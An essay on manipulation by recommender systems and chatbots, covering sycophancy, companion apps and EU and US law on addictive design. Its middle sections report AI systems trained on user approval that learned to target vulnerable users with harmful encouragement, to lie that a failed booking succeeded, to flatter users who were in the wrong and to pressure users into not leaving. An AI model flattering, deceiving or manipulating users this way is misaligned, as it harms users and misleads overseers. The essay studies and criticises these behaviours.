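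*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem easier to analyse by separating incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its training reward, as changing users' tastes did in some of the simulations. It may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that influencing people raises its reward.

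Under one definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. A system that reliably sends notifications just before people leave might have intent, whereas one that sends a single badly timed notification while trying out options at random does not. The definition does not imply that the software is conscious, nor does it relieve designers of responsibility.

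Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Coercion seems the wrong word for autoplay, because a viewer may see the countdown, wish it weren't there and carry on watching even though nobody has forced her to.

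On one definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. For autoplay, the comparison is the same service with autoplay off. The comparison is much less clear for ranking, because the alternative could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or no platform.

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems may already have learned some manipulative behaviour. Companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, as one would expect if their systems had learned that such posts hold attention. The researchers acknowledge that the supply of angry posts and people's demand for them could also be part of the explanation.

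### Does measuring an effect mean intending it?

The same analysis can apply to a company, such as one that tests autoplay, finds that people watch for longer, and keeps it. Hal Ashton, who worked on the paper with Carroll and Chan, has proposed that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

| Condition | Longer viewing | Viewing against the user's better judgement |
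|---|---|---|
| The company had alternatives | Yes | Yes |
| It can observe the result | Yes, in the test | Yes, if it asks users or inserts breaks |
| It foresees the result | Yes, after the test | Only if it has looked, or has other evidence |
| The result benefits it | Yes | Yes, since it can sell advertising either way |

By this test, the company intends people to watch for longer. Executives who kept the feature because it increased viewing could not plausibly say that they never meant it to. But an A/B test that counts minutes does not show whether people watched longer out of enjoyment or weak will. A company can therefore intend the extra viewing without intending to exploit anyone.

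If the company later surveys its users, learns that they didn't want much of the extra viewing and still keeps autoplay, it meets all four conditions for the unwanted viewing too. But the test may be too broad. A restaurant that salts its food for flavour may know that the salt makes customers thirsty, and may profit from the drinks they order, even though it doesn't add the salt to make them thirsty.

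A better test is whether the company would have acted differently without the effect. Carroll and colleagues describe a related idea, that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes of viewing a day, and the company drops any feature that adds fewer than 8. If 15 of the 20 minutes are unwanted, autoplay would add only 5 without them, and the company would drop it. The company is therefore keeping autoplay for viewing that people don't want, and if it knows this, it is hard to call that viewing a side effect. If only 5 of the minutes are unwanted, the company would keep autoplay for the other 15 anyway, and the unwanted viewing looks more like a side effect.

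Many companies may never have made this calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone without planning to lead them astray, as long as they aim to get the other person to do what they want and are reckless about how. That description fits a company well if it measures the minutes people spend on its platform, has good reason to suspect that some are unwanted, and chooses not to find out. A company with no such reason might only be careless, which is enough for manipulation on Klenk's theory but not obviously on Baron's.

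Deliberate concealment requires separate evidence. In the example of the 400 timings, nobody at the company knows what pattern the system has found, so nobody can be trying to hide it. If an analyst then discovers the pattern and the company keeps quiet in case users object, its influence becomes manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, even though the notifications have not changed.

### When the user is glad of the result

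Suppose the held-back notification works. The user stays on the app, sees that an old school friend is in town, meets him for dinner and is very glad she did. Most of these theorists would still say that the company manipulated her. Sunstein makes the same point about a seller who manipulates a customer into buying a car that the customer ends up enjoying.

Whether the company wronged her is more controversial. If manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, she has no complaint. Few philosophers accept that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly because people still disagree about whether a nudge is manipulative even when they agree that it does good. Many instead think manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy or treats them as things to operate. But Sarah Buss argues that it leaves people able to make their own choices and is a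 normal part of romance. Shlomo Cohen thinks it isn't typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to smooth over awkward moments.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives an objection to manipulation that depends only on people's welfare. Manipulators replace a person's choices about her own life with those of an outsider who probably knows less about it. This objection may apply less strongly to a platform, which has years of data on each user and may sometimes predict what she will enjoy better than she can. But the company also earns money when she stays, so it won't necessarily use what it knows for her benefit. The dinner was a lucky result, since the system would also have sent the notification if it had led to an hour of quarrels.

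Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision has probably done the right thing, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. Platforms can rarely justify manipulation this way, because they can usually ask users instead. A company that believes people will be glad of late notifications could explain how they work and let people choose them.

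Agreeing in advance is also better evidence than approving afterwards. People can come to approve of a habit because they have it, as the student with the productivity videos may have done. The learner asked for her streak before it could influence what she wanted. She may still dread it by June, and her original request would then be a poor excuse for making it hard to switch off.

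## Chatbots trained on user approval

A recommender system can only choose among posts and videos that somebody has already made. A chatbot writes something new for each user, so if its developer rewards it for pleasing people, the reward affects what it writes. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his sister might find posts in his feed about other people's selfish siblings, while a chatbot can tell him that his own sister was wrong.

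### How user reactions shape a chatbot

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing these signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One common signal comes from a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Another is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give a reply.

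Companies also use user reactions to decide which version to release. OpenAI A/B tests a promising version on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

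Users often give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice or found out whether it was any good. The rating can therefore be a poor guide to what people want, although it is a stated preference and so seems better than watch time.

### Learning whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when trained to maximise user ratings. The study used small models, mainly one from Meta, while other language models played the users and rated the answers.

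In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training, though the original model had almost never done so. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice.

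A made-up example shows why targeting pays. Suppose that out of every 100 users, 98 mostly want candour and two mostly want encouragement.

| Chatbot's answers | Approval among the 98 | Approval among the two | Thumbs-up per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0 |
| Encouraging only with the two | 80% | 90% | 80.2 |

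The chatbot that treats the two groups differently scores highest, and it can tell them apart by what they write. Average approval rises by only 1.2 points, so a developer looking at averages would hardly notice. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

Standard tests for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, did not detect the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Filtering the training data only partly helped. In another setting, a chatbot learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove such lies from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

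All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent, although the chatbot also targeted them without that description. Like the simulated feeds that changed users' tastes, the experiments can't show how many real people would reward bad advice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

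OpenAI had a related problem with real users in spring 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

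The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a candid answer about the cafe scores 0.9 for quality and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and has a 0.8 chance. If quality and approval are added with equal weight, the candid answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. If approval counts double, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.0 to 1.9, even though the answers and the users are the same.

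Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and the users who tried the update liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

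Ratings and return visits therefore both favoured a version that the company soon judged to be a mistake. The test was probably too short to show whether people would tire of the flattery. ChatGPT's most vocal users did, and complained as soon as the update came out. Perhaps people enjoy praise only until they see the chatbot praise an obviously bad idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe.

### Flattery in a quarrel

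*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery was in 11 models and how it affected people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

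The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. After eight exchanges, those who used the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about half a point higher and were more inclined to use it again.

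In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel, read a reply and wrote to the other person. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint of the paper that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Without a neutral chatbot, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. People can also be expected to prefer agreement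 to condemnation, and a good friend might offer neither. The researchers did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

### Approval at the time and regret later

Cheng and colleagues questioned people straight after the conversation, so they could not learn whether anyone later regretted taking the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regret in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used Claude models to check 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", a risk that the conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Some people, for example, asked Claude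 for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

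| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values | Well below average |

The last row includes conversations in which people had sent a message drafted by Claude and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The row's low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifiers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. The ratings cover whole conversations, and the researchers did not follow people over time, so the comparison can't show how many users approved of an answer and later changed their minds. It does show that users generally give good ratings to a kind of conversation that some people come to regret.

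A company could get better evidence by asking a sample of users a week later whether they had followed the advice and were glad they had. This would help with the messages users regretted, but not with false beliefs, since most people who had adopted one showed no regret. For example, a man who became convinced by a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him might rate it even more highly a week later.

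High ratings are not always a bad sign. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. For example, a shy man may be glad, even on reflection, that somebody else wrote his love letter.

Users' approval does not necessarily carry over into a chatbot's behaviour, either. The researchers tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Picking the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. A developer can therefore use human feedback without copying everything that users reward, although this preference model did little to discourage disempowering answers.

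### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short chats on each app and ended every chat with a farewell.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

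The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six scripted replies and could leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
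| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and anger led them to send more messages, often to object. Enjoyment did not keep them there. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. A company that counted messages would record all of this as engagement, even though the users had just said they wanted to leave.

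The delays were short, and the researchers paid everyone to take part. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that tracked long-term retention might therefore drop the begging and the arm-grabbing but keep the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest.

The audit also can't show why the apps produce these replies, which matters for theories of manipulation that require intent. A company might have instructed the model to write them, training on engagement might have favoured them, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction. The contrast with Flourish suggests that commercial incentives contribute, but Flourish is only one app.

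### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Evidence about longer use is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and using its voice mode made no difference. But, as with social media, loneliness may lead to heavier use rather than result from it.

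OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Mark Zuckerberg made the same inference about Instagram, but OpenAI's own test of the flattering update is a reason to doubt it.

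The company's practice that year only partly matched the statement. In August, it began suggesting breaks during long sessions and released GPT-5, a default model that flattered users less. Some users found GPT-5 cold. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal is consistent with the statement, since a more useful product would also attract more users, but it gave staff a reason to make the chatbot warmer whether or not that helped them.

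By November, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". Someone who chooses "candid" says how she wants the chatbot to treat her before it flatters her. If users who chose "candid" still gave more thumbs-up ratings to flattering answers, OpenAI would have good evidence that the ratings reward flattery those users had decided they did not want.

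## How courts and regulators treat addictive and manipulative design

Judges and regulators usually decide narrow questions, such as whether an interface deceives its users or whether a company took reasonable care. They rarely have to decide whether a platform gives people what they want. Different laws cover deception, impaired choice, risk to wellbeing and negligent design, so a feature can break one and comply with the others. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

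| Legal route | Main idea | What someone has to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (EU) | Deception, impaired choice | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their decisions | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 (EU) | Risk to wellbeing | The company did not properly assess the risks of its design | In force; findings on TikTok and Meta are preliminary |
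| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Impaired choice | The practice is likely to impair consumers' decisions and change what they choose | In force; its application to addictive design is open to argument |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Deception, impaired choice, compulsive use | Depends on the article | Proposal |
| Negligence (California) | Negligent design | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this was a substantial factor in harming the claimant | Jury verdict, which an appeal could overturn |

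### Europe's case against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". But the ban doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. That exception could cover much of what a platform does to keep its customers, so critics of autoplay may be unable to rely on Article 25.

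The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has instead relied on Article 34. This article requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and a related article requires them to reduce those risks. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company deceived anyone or that a particular user came to harm.

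In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that an app which keeps "rewarding" people with new videos can push them into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Verfassungsblog (2026) uses the TikTok case to sketch a theory of digital wellbeing in EU law.

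The Commission suggested that TikTok change its design, or it could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every means available.

In July, the Commission turned to Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine the company up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. In November, the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which a feed supplies more and more material of one kind. Rabbit holes raise a different problem from autoplay, because a user could fall into one without staying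 longer than she planned.

These findings are preliminary, not rulings, despite the word "breach" in Stanciuc's headline. They set out the Commission's case so that the company can see the evidence and reply. The Commission may then drop the case, accept binding promises to change the design or adopt a final decision. It can fine the company for the breach only through a final decision, which the company can contest in the EU's courts.

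The public evidence is stronger for the Commission's complaint about autoplay than for its complaint about infinite scroll. The Netflix trial found that autoplay lengthens viewing, but nobody has published a comparable test of infinite scroll. The platforms may well have run such tests, and the Commission can demand their internal data. A company that has never measured the effect of infinite scroll would also find it hard to argue that it assessed the risk.

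### Whether consumer law already bans it

One way to challenge addictive design under EU consumer law is to argue that it impairs consumers' choices. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits "undue influence", which roughly means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that this already makes some common designs illegal, specifically interfaces that use data about people, together with one or more of their behavioural tendencies, to make them spend longer on a service. The article also argues that if the ban on undue influence does not cover these interfaces, the directive's general ban on unfair practices does.

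The general ban covers a practice only if it can appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and thereby lead them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Watching another video is less obviously a transactional decision than buying a fridge. But according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, lawyers have come to read the phrase broadly, and the proposed replacement for the directive would confirm that continuing to use a service counts.

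On that reading, autoplay seems to meet the second requirement, since people without it watch less. The first requirement is harder to prove. A viewer who sees a five-second countdown knows what will happen if she does nothing, so a company can say that her decision was informed. A regulator would have to argue that someone can know all the relevant facts and still be in no state to use them, such as at one in the morning. A regulator could more easily challenge a notification that an app holds back until its user is about to leave, because she doesn't know why it arrived when it did.

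### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the existing rules predate the "data and attention economy" and mentions risks to consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing" as well as to their money. The proposal is not law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and can amend it. As drafted, the regulation would apply 12 months after coming into force.

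Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to otherwise "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would cover every business with an online interface, not only platforms. Because the interface need only be "likely" to have these effects, a regulator could act before anyone could show that it had misled a consumer.

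An annex lists ten deceptive practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated refusal procedures (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). An app that falsely told a user that a friend had mentioned her would therefore break the law, regardless of her state of mind.

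The draft is less strict about addictive features. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. As paraphrased by Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, the test is whether a company designed a feature to encourage such use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Under this test, a company could not defend itself by choosing not to find out whether its users wanted the extra viewing, though it could under some accounts of manipulation.

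| Practice | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notifications and nagging after a refusal | Ban | Ban |
| Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks | The service must offer an off switch | The proposed KIDS Act also covers addictive design |
| Paid loot boxes (game purchases with unknown contents) | The service must disclose the odds and offer an off switch | Ban |

The KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September, would also keep children under 13 off social media. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

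The off switch would also apply to chatbots that simulate a human relationship to keep people talking, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026). A companion app that sends messages pleading with users not to leave might have to let them turn those messages off. If the messages amount to manipulation under Article 10, however, the company would have to remove them for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, wants the text to settle how the two articles fit together, so that companies can't use an off switch as a defence for manipulation.

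### Off switches and defaults

European Digital Rights wanted companies to leave addictive features off until a user asks for them. The Commission considered this for all users and rejected it, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves and then annoy them. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design favoured an opt-in. That figure is a poor guide to public opinion, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action or didn't respond.

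Evidence on defaults is more useful. In Meta's internal comparison of settings that hide the number of likes, far more people kept the setting when it was already on than switched it on themselves. If people treat autoplay similarly, only a small fraction of those who would be content without it will use an off switch. Turning autoplay off by default would also inconvenience people, since many in the Netflix trial planned to restore it. But they could restore it in a moment, whereas someone who has never noticed how much longer autoplay keeps them watching has no reason to look for the switch.

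Even people who use the off switch may not stick to their choice, as the snoozed limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggest. They can turn autoplay back on as impulsively as they can watch another video. Delaying changes until the next day, as in that experiment, would make the switch more useful to people with weak self-control, but it would annoy those who had changed their minds.

Other groups are more pleased with the proposal. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation called it a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money, according to Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026). Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says the aim is "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The newspaper also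 quotes critics who accuse the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros".

### Objections from industry

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission during its consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) reports a similar complaint about the finished proposal from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, which says that several authorities would police nearly the same practices under different laws. The laws do overlap, since Article 10 repeats much of Article 25. But the exception in Article 25 leaves a gap, and the 2005 directive fills it only if read broadly, a reading that companies could fight in court for years.

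CCIA Europe also warns that the ban on asking people to reconsider a choice could apply to reminders to switch on two-step login. Lawmakers could fix that by exempting security prompts. CCIA Europe's privacy objection is harder to meet. The draft would also treat as vulnerable any consumer whose judgement is impaired by a serious "misfortune or circumstance", and companies would have to take account of vulnerabilities they could reasonably foresee. CCIA Europe fears that companies would have to monitor people for signs of addiction or debt. The draft does say that companies need not collect extra data to identify vulnerable people, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that provision is in the articles on personalised advertising and pricing. A company could avoid some of this monitoring by making a feature safe for everybody.

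The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category", because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also asks whether books and television would count as addictive if "excessive" use is enough.

ITIF is right that the label suggests a diagnosis that few users would receive. But the draft applies to compulsive or excessive use, which is a wider problem than clinical addiction, and the evidence on self-set limits suggests that this problem exists. The point about books is stronger, because "excessive" means nothing without a standard. Regulators could set the standard at the amount of use people would choose in advance, then test whether a feature pushes them past it. A gripping novel might also fail that test, though it can't adapt to each reader as a feed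 can.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and the recurring cost to business at €678 million. Those totals cover the whole package, including rules on subscriptions and hidden charges, so they don't show that the off switch alone is worth its cost. The value of lost time also depends on how many hours the Commission treats as unwanted and how it values each hour. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the loss to each person from self-control problems is small.

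### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said their platforms had addicted her from childhood. At the trial, Mark Zuckerberg defended time spent as a sign of value. According to 张, the court heard that K.G.M. spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She testified that beauty filters and recommended content fed her worries about her looks, and she later developed body dysmorphia and depression.

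American law gives plaintiffs a strong reason to attack the design of platforms, as her lawyers did. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a claim that particular videos had harmed her would probably have failed. A negligence claim, however, concerns the company's own conduct. In California, a jury has to decide whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The failure need not be the only cause, so jurors can find for a plaintiff even if they think family troubles or bullying also played a part.

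However, design and content are hard to separate, because infinite scroll would not keep people up at night if the content were dull. Defendants can argue that a claim about addictive design is really about the videos, while plaintiffs can answer that the company chose the system that delivers them late at night.

The judge refused to void the verdict, but an appeal could still overturn it. Judges usually decide whether to override a jury mainly by asking whether the evidence could support the jury's conclusion, so a refusal does not mean the judge would have decided the case the same way.

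Four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta, 张 reports. They accuse the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook minors and of concealing the platforms' effects on teenagers' mental health. The concealment claim alleges deception in what Meta told the public, not in what its interface showed users. No court has awarded the sum, which is about seven times Meta's annual turnover, judging by the maximum fine the company faces in Europe.

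### Reading the company documents

Internal documents matter in these cases because they can show what a company intended and what it knew. Zuckerberg's 2015 email about raising users' time is good evidence that Meta wanted people to spend longer on its apps, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted them to do so against their better judgement.

Another document from 2015 would be more damaging. According to 张, it recorded an internal discussion about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. If an executive proposed this and the company acted on it, Meta intended to exploit its users. If a researcher raised it as a danger, the document would show that Meta knew of a risk, which helps a negligence claim but is weaker evidence of intent. 张 only paraphrases the discussion, so it is unclear which of these happened.

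The same document can also be evidence of different things in different cases. In a negligence case, internal research that finds harm helps to show that the company could have foreseen it. In a deception case, lawyers would compare the research with the company's public statements at the time. Both uses discourage companies from studying their users carefully, because the research can become evidence against them. The European duty to assess risks creates the opposite incentive, since a platform can break the law by failing to assess them.

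### From one plaintiff to other users

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a trial of one claim that helps both sides judge what many similar claims may be worth but does not decide them. A civil jury hears about one person's life in detail and needs to find only that an allegation is more likely true than not. K.G.M. was also a far heavier user than the average adult in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

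If a platform seriously harms a small minority of its users, a jury can rightly find for one of them even if experiments in which people quit the platform show almost no average effect. A verdict against a whole platform also doesn't establish which feature caused the harm, because jurors can conclude that the design was a substantial factor without working out how much of the harm came from autoplay, beauty filters or ranking.

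Clay Calvert, a media-law specialist quoted by 张, expects that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink their design. The series would have to be long if awards stayed at $6 million, because it would take about 2,000 of them to equal the largest fine Meta could face under the Digital Services Act.

A final decision against TikTok under Article 34 would establish that the platform failed to assess a risk, which can be a breach even if the risk later proves to be small. But regulators are right not to wait for proof of harm to the average user. On a platform with 45 million users in the EU, the smallest that the duty covers, a serious harm to 1% of them would affect 450,000 people.
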